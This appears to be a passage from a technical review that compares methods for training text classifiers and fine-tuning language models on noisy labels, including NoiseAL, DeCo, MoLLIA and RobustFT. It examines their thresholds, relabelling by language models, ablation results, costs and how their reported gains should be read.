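3. Fit two bell curves to the losses, as DivideMix does, to estimate the probability that each label is correct.
4. Apply a fixed cut-off to this probability. Consistency examples above the cut-off form the clean set, and those below it form the purified set. Discrepancy examples above it form the hard set.
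5. Have GPT-3.5 relabel the purified set.
6. Train on the three sets with a different loss for each.

Each classifier has its own threshold for each example, which in epoch t is

τ(t) = λp(t) + (1 − λ)τ(t − 1).

Here p(t) is the classifier's highest confidence in any class, λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and τ(0) is 0. The threshold changes because classifiers become more confident in wrong labels as they memorise them.

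If the label is the classifier's top prediction, its confidence is p(t), and the condition p(t) > λp(t) + (1 − λ)τ(t − 1) reduces to p(t) > τ(t − 1). The label then passes if the classifier is more confident than its running average from earlier epochs. If the label isn't the top prediction, it almost never passes with BERT, because λ is at least 0.96 and the label would need at least 96% of the top class's confidence. The BiLSTM has a lower λ, so its test is less strict.

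#### One mislabelled article

Suppose a sports article about a football club's stock-market listing has the wrong label "business". The example below uses Yuan and colleagues' settings for AGNews, with λ at 0.98 for BERT and 0.5 for the BiLSTM, and a cut-off of 0.2. The confidences are invented.

| Classifier | Old threshold | Confidence in business | New threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
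| BERT | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.598 | Passes |
| BiLSTM | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.475 | Passes |

Both classifiers accept the label, so the article goes into the consistency set. But BERT's loss on it is 0.51, which is high if BERT is already nearly certain about most articles. If the bell curves give the label an 8% chance of being correct, the article goes to the purified set.

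GPT-3.5 then receives a description of the task, the five most similar articles in the clean set with their labels, the article itself, and an instruction to think step by step. Similarity is the cosine between the articles' text features. GPT-3.5 answers five times with some randomness, and the majority answer becomes the new label.

If the label had failed the BiLSTM's test and the bell curves had given it a 30% chance of being correct, the article would have joined the hard set and kept the label "business". If both classifiers had confidently predicted sports, the label would have failed both tests. Under the printed rules, the article would then belong to no set and would not be sent to GPT-3.5, even though its label would be one of the easiest errors to spot.

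The published counts suggest that the code doesn't follow the printed rules. In a run on Trec with 20% asymmetric noise, 730 of the 1,068 wrong labels were in the purified set at epoch 3. Under the printed rules, this would require BERT to rank the wrong class first, or very nearly first, on all 730 questions after only a little training.

#### Three losses

Both classifiers train on the clean set with ordinary cross-entropy and on the purified set with the more tolerant reverse cross-entropy.

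Only BERT trains on the hard set, and it does so on blends of two examples. With a blending weight of 0.7, 70% of one article's internal representation is combined with 30% of another's, and their labels are combined in the same proportions to form the target. This makes individual labels harder to memorise. The total loss is the sum over the three sets, so larger sets have more influence.

### Scores at 20 and 40 percent noise

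Yuan and colleagues compared NoiseAL with plain BERT and six noise-robust methods, including co-teaching, confident learning and SelfMix. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Data and noise | Plain BERT | Best of the six | NoiseAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trec, 20% symmetric | 94.64 | 95.88 | 97.16 |
| Trec, 40% symmetric | 87.45 | 89.80 | 96.40 |
| Trec, 40% asymmetric | 85.72 | 89.00 | 95.80 |
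| AGNews, 20% symmetric | 90.68 | 92.17 | 93.92 |
| AGNews, 40% symmetric | 84.43 | 89.88 | 93.05 |
| AGNews, 40% instance-dependent | 85.72 | 89.44 | 92.70 |
| IMDB, 20% symmetric | 84.44 | 90.81 | 92.78 |
| IMDB, 40% symmetric | 64.92 | 87.12 | 91.71 |
| IMDB, 40% instance-dependent | 74.66 | 82.44 | 90.23 |

BERT trained on clean labels scored 97.20% on Trec, 94.05% on AGNews and 92.98% on IMDB. GPT-3.5 with no examples in its prompt scored 61.60%, 82.92% and 90.76%.

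NoiseAL's most impressive result is on Trec. At 40% symmetric noise, it recovered 92% of the accuracy that plain BERT lost to the noise, even though its annotator alone gets almost four in ten questions wrong.

On sentiment, NoiseAL adds little to asking GPT-3.5 directly. It scored 90.23% on IMDB with instance-dependent noise, slightly below GPT-3.5. On SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, it scored between 89.3% and 90.1% at 40% noise, while GPT-3.5 scored 90.7% with no training data. A developer might still want a small classifier because it is cheaper to run, but could train one on data labeled entirely by GPT-3.5.

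NoiseAL's gain also depends on the baseline. On Trec with 40% symmetric noise, plain RoBERTa, a better-trained relative of BERT, scored 92.3% and NoiseAL built on RoBERTa scored 95.7%, a gain of 3.4 points compared with 9.0 for BERT. On AGNews with the same noise, Zhu and colleagues had reached 92.4% with plain BERT and early stopping, less than a point below NoiseAL, although the two teams split the data differently.

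### How clean the sets are

The run on Trec with 20% asymmetric noise also shows how well the sorting works.

| Set | Correct labels, epoch 3 | Correct labels, epoch 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2,919 of 2,933 (99.5%) | 3,145 of 3,167 (99.3%) |
| Purified, before relabelling | 159 of 889 (17.9%) | 133 of 915 (14.5%) |
| Purified, after relabelling | 567 of 889 (63.8%) | 907 of 915 (99.1%) |
| Hard | 1,077 of 1,345 (80.1%) | 982 of 1,219 (80.6%) |

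The clean set has almost no wrong labels and the purified set has mostly wrong ones, as the method requires, so GPT-3.5 rarely has a chance to replace a correct label with a wrong one. At epoch 3, SelfMix split the same data barely better than chance, with 80.9% correct labels in its supposedly clean group and 79.7% in the other.

NoiseAL's hard set is no cleaner than the dataset as a whole, which has 80.4% correct labels. The moving threshold may be partly responsible. If a classifier's confidence in a correct label drops from 99% in one epoch to 97% in the next, the example can miss the threshold because the classifier's confidence is now below the running average. Many ordinary examples could end up in the hard set this way.

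Across the three sets, 11.7% of the labels used in training were wrong at epoch 3 and 5.0% at epoch 6. Of the 267 wrong labels left at epoch 6, 237 were in the hard set, where BERT trains on them only in blended form.

GPT-3.5's improvement is harder to explain. Its labels were 63.8% correct at epoch 3, then 89.1%, 96.1% and 99.1%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small and large models improving each other. But the clean set that supplies the prompt examples was already 99.5% correct at epoch 3 and grew by only 8%, and the team had computed in advance the text features used to find similar examples. The purified set may instead have contained easier questions later on. On SST-2, the share of correct labels fell from 97.9% to 93.4%, then rose to 96.3% and 98.7%.

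### Which parts matter

Yuan and colleagues removed one part of NoiseAL at a time. The table gives accuracy at 40% symmetric noise. It omits the asymmetric results because the published figures for Trec and SST-2 are identical in every row where a part was removed, probably because of a copying error.

| Version | Trec | AGNews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NoiseAL | 96.40 | 93.05 | 91.71 |
| Without the second classifier | 90.00 | 86.42 | 72.10 |
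| Without the moving threshold | 87.80 | 87.83 | 71.20 |
| Without the hard set | 94.60 | 90.47 | 88.24 |
| Without the purified set | 93.40 | 92.12 | 87.36 |
| Without the clean set | 95.40 | 92.83 | 89.82 |
| Plain BERT | 87.45 | 84.43 | 64.92 |

Sorting the data contributes more to NoiseAL's gain over plain BERT than relabelling it. Without the purified set, the classifiers receive no labels from GPT-3.5 but still keep 66% of that gain on Trec, 84% on IMDB and 89% on AGNews. Removing the clean set from training reduces the gain surprisingly little, so the set may be useful mainly as a source of prompt examples.

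The second classifier helps most when it differs from BERT. On Trec with 40% symmetric noise, pairing BERT with a BiLSTM gave 96.4% accuracy, while pairing it with a second BERT gave between 93.2% and 94.8%, depending on the second BERT's dropout rate. At 20% asymmetric noise, one pair of BERTs beat the BiLSTM version by 0.8 points, a difference of only four of Trec's 500 test questions.

The loss used on GPT-3.5's labels also matters. On AGNews with 40% symmetric noise, training on them with ordinary cross-entropy gave 91.6% accuracy, worse than leaving them out, while reverse cross-entropy gave 93.1%. The same order held in all six AGNews noise settings.

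#### Why a weak annotator needs good examples

GPT-3.5 can score low on Trec even if it understands the questions, because it has to guess the dataset's labeling conventions. Trec sorts questions into broad classes such as entity, description and human. "What is gymnophobia?" is labeled a description, for example, although a phobia is arguably an entity. Giving GPT-3.5 a similar question with its correct label shows it which convention applies.

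The large model would learn the wrong convention from wrongly labelled examples. At epoch 3 only 0.5% of the clean set's labels were wrong, so if the errors are scattered at random, all five examples are correct in about 98% of prompts. If the examples came from the unsorted data, all five would be correct in only 34% of prompts.

The examples also help more when they resemble the question. At 40% asymmetric noise on Trec, NoiseAL scored 95.8% with similar examples, 94.6% with random ones from the clean set and 94.5% with none. It scored 94.6% without the instruction to reason step by step. These effects are small because GPT-3.5 labels only part of the data and the loss reduces the effect of its mistakes.

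#### Cost and tuning

Yuan and colleagues put the cost of GPT-3.5 at $0.39 for five runs on Trec, or about 26,000 tokens per run. This looks far too low. If the purified set has about 900 questions, as it did in the run above, 26,000 tokens is only 29 per question, even with a single epoch. A prompt with five examples needs many times that. If each prompt has 250 tokens and gets five answers of 50 tokens each, a run of four epochs would use 1.8 million tokens and cost about $5.40 at the same price, still much less than paying people to relabel the questions.

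Tuning is a bigger burden because the team chose λ for BERT from five values and λ for the BiLSTM from nine on small datasets, which makes 45 combinations. The cut-off also varies, from 0.1 on Trec to 0.6 on IMDB. The team advises raising λ for large datasets and lowering it for small ones, but their best value for the BiLSTM on AGNews, their largest dataset, was the lowest in its range. A developer would therefore need trusted examples to test the settings.

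NoiseAL also works only for multi-class classification, where each text has exactly one label from a fixed list. The team left texts with several labels, and labels arranged in a hierarchy, to future work.

### DeCo and rare classes

NoiseAL applies the same loss cut-off to every class, so, like other small-loss methods, it handles rare classes poorly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) reports that repeated selection makes the imbalance worse, and *Debiased Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Pan, Wei and Xie, 2026) describes a similar bias towards classes that are easy to learn.

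Three of NoiseAL's four developers, Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2026), addressed this problem with a successor called DeCo in *Learning on Imbalanced Noisy Data via Debiased Sample Selection and LLM-Driven Annotation*. They first looked at R8, a set of news stories in eight classes of very different sizes, with 40% asymmetric noise. In the rare classes, wrong labels tended to have lower losses than correct ones. SelfMix never selected correct examples from the rarest class, which had 68 stories.

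DeCo keeps NoiseAL's general plan but changes four parts:

- Several output layers on a single BERT replace the BiLSTM. In each round one layer, chosen at random, learns from the data while the others select it, so a layer doesn't train on its own choices.
- The loss cut-off applies within each class. DeCo takes the examples with the lowest losses from each class, up to a limit that is the same for all classes.
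- Every example outside the clean and hard sets goes to GPT-3.5, including those that no layer believes.
- The prompt includes a description of each class and up to ten similar clean examples from each.

The limit for each class is R × N/K, where N is the number of examples, K is the number of classes and R is a setting. On R8, with 5,485 stories and R at 0.9, the limit is 618. Five of the eight classes have fewer than 260 stories, so every story in them passes. The new cut-off protects rare classes by not filtering them, so only the confidence test can catch their errors.

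#### Results on ImbaLNL-Bench

Yuan, Chen and Zhang assembled ImbaLNL-Bench, a benchmark of imbalanced datasets with wrong labels, to test DeCo. Trec and R8 are naturally imbalanced. For three other datasets, the team removed examples to reach a chosen imbalance factor, which is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. At a factor of 10, the sizes of the four AGNews classes are in the ratio 100 : 46 : 22 : 10. The benchmark also includes datasets with errors from labelling rules.

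The table shows accuracy at 40% symmetric noise. 20ng contains posts from 20 newsgroups, and MR contains positive and negative film reviews.

| Data | Imbalance factor | Plain BERT | Best rival | DeCo | BERT, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 1 | 84.4 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| AGNews | 10 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 90.9 | 91.9 |
| AGNews | 50 | 69.1 | 83.0 | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| 20ng | 50 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
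| MR | 50 | 57.2 | 71.5 | 79.0 | 80.2 |

DeCo leads the best rival by about three to four points on AGNews and by more on the other two datasets. On 20ng it also beats training on clean labels, probably because clean labels don't correct the class imbalance, while DeCo limits how many examples the largest classes contribute. But GPT-3.5, the annotator, scored 70.0% on 20ng and 80.3% on MR when prompted with ten random examples, so DeCo has no advantage over simply prompting it on those datasets. On AGNews at an imbalance factor of 50, DeCo still beat GPT-3.5, which scored 84.2%.

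Some of the results on MR are puzzling. With balanced classes and 40% instance-dependent noise, DeCo scored 90.7%, which is higher than the 87.3% from clean labels. With symmetric noise at the same rate, it scored 82.7%.

The published comparisons on imbalanced classes don't include NoiseAL, so it is unclear how much DeCo improves on it there. On balanced AGNews with 40% symmetric noise, DeCo scored 93.25% and NoiseAL 93.05%. On Trec, their scores differ by at most half a point in all four noise settings. Trec has one very rare class, but it has little effect on overall accuracy.

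DeCo's developers also tried GPT-4 as the annotator. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 changed the score on Trec by at most 0.13 points at 20% and 40% asymmetric noise. At 60%, the score rose from 74.6% to 77.3%. The gain was still small, perhaps because wrong labels outnumber correct ones at that rate and can enter both the clean set and the prompts.

In another test, the team started without human labels. GPT-3.5 labelled all of Trec and got 38.4% of the labels wrong, and DeCo trained on those labels reached 96.4%.

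### Several language models as annotators

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Next Generation Active Learning*, also have language models supply the labels, but they start with a large pool of unlabelled texts and 50 labelled ones. In each round, their system MoLLIA chooses 50 more texts that should be especially informative, has five language models label them, and retrains a small classifier. Qi and colleagues point out that NoiseAL, despite its name, isn't active learning in the usual sense, because it doesn't use the classifier's uncertainty to choose which texts to label next.

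The five annotators are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They run on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so private data can stay on the developer's own machine.

MoLLIA combines their answers as follows:

1. Ask each model about a text several times, and record its score for each class and how often it chooses each class. With five models and six classes, this gives 60 numbers.
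2. Train a set of decision trees on the 50 labelled texts to predict the correct class from these numbers.
3. Add unlabelled texts on which the trees are at least 90% confident, and train the trees again.

The trees can learn, for instance, that one model is reliable about places but not about people, a difference that a majority vote doesn't take into account. The table shows the percentage of correct labels. PubMed here is a set of sentences from medical abstracts, sorted into five classes.

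| Data | Best single model | Majority vote | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 83.5 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| IMDB | 95.0 | 94.2 | 95.4 |
| Trec | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| PubMed | 73.1 | 68.0 | 77.7 |

The trained combination did best on all four datasets. Voting did worse than the best single model on each, because weaker models can outvote a stronger one. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which single model is best, since it was Yi on Trec and IMDB and Gemma on the other two.

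Even the combined labels are wrong for 19.6% of Trec questions, so MoLLIA reduces the effect of wrong labels in two ways. It halves the weight of a label if the small classifier from the previous round predicted a different class. It also uses negative labels, which are classes that all five models give a probability below 0.001. For each negative label k, the loss includes −log(1 − p(k)), which penalises the classifier for giving that class a high probability.

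Negative labels are much more reliable than ordinary ones. On Trec, they correctly ruled out 25% of all question-class pairs and wrongly ruled out only 0.01%. Models that disagree on whether a question is about an entity or a description may still all rule out a number. In Qi and colleagues' ablation, negative labels improved the classifier more than down-weighting did.

With both techniques, the small classifier came close to one trained on human labels, and on IMDB it did slightly better. The process needs the 50 labelled texts, although Qi and colleagues describe it as free of human annotation. They also validated the decision trees on each dataset's labelled validation set, which has 452 questions for Trec and almost 30,000 sentences for PubMed, far more labelled data than the method is meant to require.

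## RobustFT: a language model cleans its own fine-tuning answers

NoiseAL, DeCo and MoLLIA choose labels from a short list. Open questions have no such list, and two correct answers may share almost no words, so a method has to check whether answers mean the same thing before it can count votes or find disagreements.

Losses are harder to interpret too. Suppose a model gives each of the 20 tokens in a correct answer a probability of 90%, for an average loss of 0.11 per token. Replacing one token with a wrong name that has a probability of 1% raises the average to 0.33. Another correct answer, with less likely wording, might have a probability of 60% on every token and an average loss of 0.51. Small-loss selection would rank the wrong answer above this correct one. *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models* (Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues, 2025)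 reports that noise detectors designed for models such as BERT don't carry over directly to models that generate text, because the two kinds of model learn differently.

In RobustFT, the model to be fine-tuned does this checking and rewriting itself. Luo and colleagues describe a team of expert models but also say the system needs no external models, so the experts are probably one model given different prompts.

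### From a noisy answer to a training target

Let q be a question, y the answer in the dataset and M the model before fine-tuning.

1. The model answers directly: a₁ = M(q).
2. It answers again after reasoning step by step, criticising its reasoning and retrying: a₂ = M_reason(q, M_reflect(M_reason(q, …))).
3. A checker compares both answers with the given one: r = Checker(y, a₁, a₂). If r = 1, the example is trusted and keeps its answer. If r = 0, it is suspect.
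4. An encoder turns each question into a vector, h = Encoder(q). For each suspect question, the system retrieves the k trusted questions with the most similar vectors.
5. The model answers the suspect question with those examples in its prompt: a₃ = M(q | k trusted questions and answers).
6. A reviewer merges the two more careful answers into a new label: ỹ = Review(q, a₃, a₂).
7. The system ranks the suspect examples by the average token loss of a₃ and keeps the share β with the lowest values, by default half.
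8. The developer fine-tunes M on the trusted examples and the surviving rewritten ones, with ordinary cross-entropy.

For an answer of N tokens, the score in step 7 is

H(a₃) = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

where pⱼ is the probability the model gave the j-th token. Luo and colleagues call this entropy, but it only measures how probable the model found the one answer it wrote. Entropy would also take into account the tokens it could have written instead.

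In an invented example, the question is "A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?" and the options are 40, 45, 50 and 90 km/h. The dataset gives 50 as the answer, but the right answer is 40 because the car covers 120 km in three hours.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45, the average of the two speeds |
| Answer after reasoning and reflection | 40 |
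| Checker | No two answers agree, so the example is suspect |
| Answer with three similar trusted questions | 40, with a probability of 80% |
| Reviewer | 40 |
| Average token loss | −log 0.8 = 0.22, if the answer is a single token |

The example now has the right label, but it enters the training set only if its loss of 0.22 is in the lower half of the losses for suspect questions.

Luo and colleagues don't give the checker's exact rule. The rule could require all three answers to match, or accept a label that matches either of the model's answers. If the dataset's label had been 45, the first rule would flag it and the second would accept it.

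The reviewer doesn't receive the dataset's answer either. If the checker flags a correct label by mistake, that label can return only if the model produces it independently. Step 7 uses the loss of a₃, even when the reviewer prefers a₂. If a₃ had been 45 with a probability of 95% and the reviewer had chosen 40, the new label of 40 would probably be kept because the model was confident in 45, which the reviewer had rejected.

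The procedure also requires generating a lot of text. With one round of reflection, each example requires a direct answer, two attempts at reasoning and a critique. For 1,000 examples, half of them suspect, this takes about 5,000 generations before training starts, not counting the checker.

### What each part contributes

Luo and colleagues removed one part at a time and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting data. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

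| Version | MMLU, 30% noise | MMLU, 50% | MMLU, 70% | ARC, 30% | ARC, 50% | ARC, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Without the checker | 65.3 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| Without selection | 65.7 | 65.1 | 64.6 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Without the reasoned answer | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Without the answer from examples | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
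| Without the reviewer | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Untouched model | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 |

Without the checker, the system does no better than the model before fine-tuning. At 30% noise the two scores are identical on both datasets, probably by coincidence, and at higher rates the fine-tuned model is slightly worse. Luo and colleagues don't explain what happens to the data in this version. The model more likely rewrote every answer than trusted every label, because trusting them all would be plain fine-tuning, which scored only 59.5% on MMLU at 30% noise. That would explain the lack of improvement, since a model has little to learn from its own answers.

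Selection matters almost as much. Without it, the less certain half of the rewritten answers goes back into the training data, and RobustFT loses 2.5 of the 2.9 points it gained on MMLU at 30% noise.

The other parts have small effects. Removing the reviewer lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points. The scores seem to come from single training runs, so some of these differences could be chance. Luo and colleagues repeated a separate test five times, but they varied the wording of the instructions, not the training. It is also unclear how they selected examples without a₃, since the selection score depends on it.

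The RobustFT paper also reports that the method lowers the model's perplexity, the exponential of average token loss, and presents this as a sign of more reliable predictions. But training on answers chosen for their low loss should make a model more confident whether or not the answers are right.

#### How much to keep and how many examples to retrieve

On MMLU, Luo and colleagues varied the share of rewritten answers kept from 30% to 70%. Accuracy was highest when they kept 40% to 50% and fell clearly above that. They attribute the drop to wrong answers among the less certain ones. They also varied the number of retrieved examples from one to five. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off between three and five.

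RobustFT describes three examples as the default here, although its experimental set-up appears to specify four. The plateau suggests that this matters little. A bigger concern is that the paper mentions only training and test data, so these settings may have been compared on the test questions. The best share to keep should also depend on how many rewritten answers are right, which a developer can't measure without trusted labels.

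### When agreement is evidence

RobustFT assumes that a label is more likely to be right if the model agrees with it. An example with 1,000 four-option questions shows when this holds. The labels have 30% symmetric noise, and the model gets 65% of the questions right, about the level of the untouched Llama model on MMLU. For simplicity, the checker in this example compares each label with only one answer from the model.

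When the model answers a question correctly, the checker always judges the label correctly. Of the 650 questions the model gets right, 455 have correct labels, which the checker passes, and 195 have wrong labels, which it flags.

The checker flags correct labels when the model doesn't know the answer. It flags all 245 correct labels among the other 350 questions, and these are the labels that could have taught the model something new. Reasoning or retrieved examples may recover some of the right answers, but selection favours the ones the model is already confident about.

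In the last case, the model and the annotator make the same mistake. Of the 105 wrong labels on questions the model gets wrong, about 35 match its answer by chance and pass. The trusted set therefore has 490 labels, of which 7% are wrong. The error rate was 30% for the dataset's labels and 35% for the model's own answers, so keeping only the labels that match the model's answers removes many errors from both. This also suggests why the checker is so important in the ablation.

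Shared mistakes are more common when the wrong labels are plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a rate of 87% among models that failed the same legal question. The table repeats the calculation above with these rates.

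| Chance that a wrong label matches the model's wrong answer | Trusted labels that are wrong, 30% noise | 50% noise | 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 12% | 24% | 43% |
| 87% | 17% | 32% | 52% |

These figures are a rough guide to what happens when another language model labels the data. They may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes wrong labels are spread evenly over easy and hard questions. If the annotator and the model tend to fail on the same questions, more wrong labels will pass.

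Kim and colleagues found both kinds of checking error when they used one model to judge others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked down right answers that it couldn't produce itself.

A second answer is of limited help because models share errors. Models from the same company or with the same architecture share more of them, and so do more accurate models, even from different companies. On the Colombian legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. RobustFT's two answers probably come from the same model, so the second is useful mainly where reasoning corrects a mistake in the quick first answer, as in the speed example.

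Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flags a label if stronger models are less likely to agree with it than weaker ones. The method draws on item response theory, from educational testing, which relates the chance of a correct answer to the test taker's ability. This pattern across many models is better evidence that the label is wrong than one model's disagreement, but the method could still flag a correct label if the strongest models share a misconception.

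#### Rewriting can add errors

Correcting labels can introduce more errors than it removes. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) tested several correction methods on labels written by language models. Docta, which corrects labels by looking at similar examples, raised the average error rate from 40% to 48%. SiDyP raised the error rate on AGNews from 19% to 29.9%. The paper's own method, CANOLA, lowered the 40% average to about 32%.

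Docta's failure is relevant to RobustFT, which also relies on similar examples. If annotators make the same mistake on related questions and the checker accepts some of those labels, they will appear in the prompt as trusted. Luo and colleagues do not report the number of wrong labels before and after cleaning, which would show how often this happens.

Accuracy after training can't replace that count, because training on answers written by the model may help even if the originals contained no errors. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 92.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions lowered this to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's solutions, filtered for correct final answers, raised it to 94.6%. The dataset's solutions used a different style of reasoning from the model's. Part of the gain from relabelling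 may therefore come from a more familiar style when answers are written out in full, though this matters less when the answer is a single letter.

### Later methods for written answers

RobustFT keeps or replaces whole answers, while *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) filters single tokens. It scores each token on several attributes, sets a cut-off for each attribute from the distribution of scores, and removes the tokens classed as noisy from the loss. As with token-level robust losses, this could discount a wrong drug name and keep the rest of the answer, but words that follow from the error may stay in the training target. "Noisy" here also covers more than wrong tokens. *Token Cleaning*, a similar method, removes tokens that add little information, so it may keep a false drug name, which can look very informative.

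Unlike RobustFT, *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) rebuilds the question as well as the answer. It starts with instruction examples that have low quality scores. Their questions may be incomplete or their answers inadequate, but they still contain useful material. A language model combines complementary information from several examples into new pairs, which the system then checks and repairs for specific faults. It produced 54,888 pairs from 123,786 low-scoring examples. Training on the new pairs gave better average results than training on the original examples or on subsets chosen by selection methods. Since a low score can reflect poor writing as well as false content, the result doesn't show how well the system corrects factual errors.

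For code, developers can check answers by running tests instead of relying on the model's agreement. *Seed-Coder* (2025) first used a model to score answers for correctness, but this filter removed many difficult examples because hard problems had more errors. It then ran the code in an isolated environment and had the model correct it, which kept more of the hard problems. Running the code can reveal errors the model would miss, but this depends on good tests.

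*Noise-Robustness Through Noise* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the dataset unchanged and changes the LoRA adapters, using generated noisy data to make them more robust. In reinforcement learning, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) replaces a suspect reference answer with the model's most common answer if the model gives that answer steadily more often during training.

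#### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A checker that compares only final answers can't detect faulty reasoning that leads to a correct one. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted solutions to GSM8K problems with six kinds of error that a small model, OLMo-2-1B, had made, such as multiplying instead of dividing. They made versions in which only the reasoning, only the final answer, or both were wrong.

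They fine-tuned the model on 361 versions of the data, with up to 100% of the solutions corrupted, and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 43.6% of the problems after training on clean solutions and an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted.

The team then trained each model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards correct final answers. This brought the average to about 60% at every level of corruption, close to the 60.7% reached after clean fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first reached only 35.0%. Fine-tuning first on eight short addition problems with wrong answers raised the result to 69.3%, so Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution.

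The test covered one small model and one kind of problem. The recovery also depended on access to the correct final answers for all 7,473 training problems, which a developer with noisy data wouldn't have.

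## Reading the results at 30, 50 and 70 percent

The same score can look like a large or small improvement, depending on the baseline. Luo and colleagues compared RobustFT with eight alternatives. The table shows most of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | 30% noise | 50% noise | 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
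| Plain fine-tuning | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| SelfSelect | 59.1 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| SelfLabel | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| SelfRAG | 65.3 | 65.4 | 64.1 |
| NoiseAL | 66.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |

SelfSelect apparently has the model choose which examples to keep, and SelfLabel has it write its own labels. SelfRAG adds training examples to the prompt when the model answers a test question. The other two, Hermes-3 and Tulu-3, are general-purpose versions of Llama that never train on the noisy data, so we can learn little about noise from their scores.

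### An 81% gain and a 2.3-point gain

At 70% noise, Luo and colleagues report that RobustFT improves on plain fine-tuning by 81%:

(67.6 − 37.3) / 37.3 = 0.81.

The 81% is relative to the score of a model that wrong labels have badly damaged. Luo and colleagues also report that RobustFT gains 2.3 points, or 3.5%, over the untouched model. The 81% is relevant to a developer who would otherwise have trained on the data as it was. But anyone who knew that most of the labels were wrong could leave the model alone, so the 2.3 points are a better measure of what RobustFT adds.

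The relative gain is also misleading about the trend. It rises from 15% at 30% noise to 81% at 70% noise, even though RobustFT's own score falls slightly. The whole increase comes from the sharp drop in plain fine-tuning's score.

The next table covers the other four datasets. Where a cell has three scores, they are for 30%, 50% and 70% noise.

| Data | Untouched | SelfLabel | Plain fine-tuning | NoiseAL | RobustFT |
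|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 82.7 | 82.1 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 84.0 / 83.6 / 83.4 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 71.8 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 74.2 / 72.2 / 71.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.1 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 82.8 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 81.1 / 78.5 / 72.8 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 76.2 |

At 70% noise, RobustFT averages 34 points better than plain fine-tuning and 1.6 points better than the untouched model across the five datasets. It also beats NoiseAL in all 15 settings, by an average of 2.6 points. NoiseAL beats the untouched model in ten of the 15. NoiseAL does worst on DROP, where it scores below the untouched model at every noise rate, which is unsurprising because it wasn't designed for free-text answers.

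### A baseline that ignores the labels

SelfLabel scores the same at every noise rate, so it evidently doesn't use the dataset's labels. This makes it a useful control. If a method scores below SelfLabel, a developer would do better to ignore the labels and use SelfLabel.

On FPB, the set of financial news sentences, SelfLabel scores 82.8%. RobustFT scores 1.6 points higher at 30% noise, but 2.3 points lower at 50% and 6.6 points lower at 70%. At the higher rates, wrong labels probably pass RobustFT's checks and do more harm than the remaining correct labels do good.

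RobustFT's largest gain over the untouched model is 8.9 points, on FPB at 30% noise. SelfLabel achieves 7.3 of those points by training on the model's own labels, so most of the gain doesn't require any correct labels from the dataset. This training may teach the model to answer in the expected format, or it may even out scattered mistakes.

On the other four datasets, SelfLabel is slightly worse than the untouched model, and RobustFT is better than both at every noise rate. This doesn't prove that RobustFT learns from those datasets' labels, because it also uses step-by-step reasoning and retrieved examples to produce more careful answers, while SelfLabel may use only quick ones. A fairer control would train on similarly careful answers without consulting the labels.

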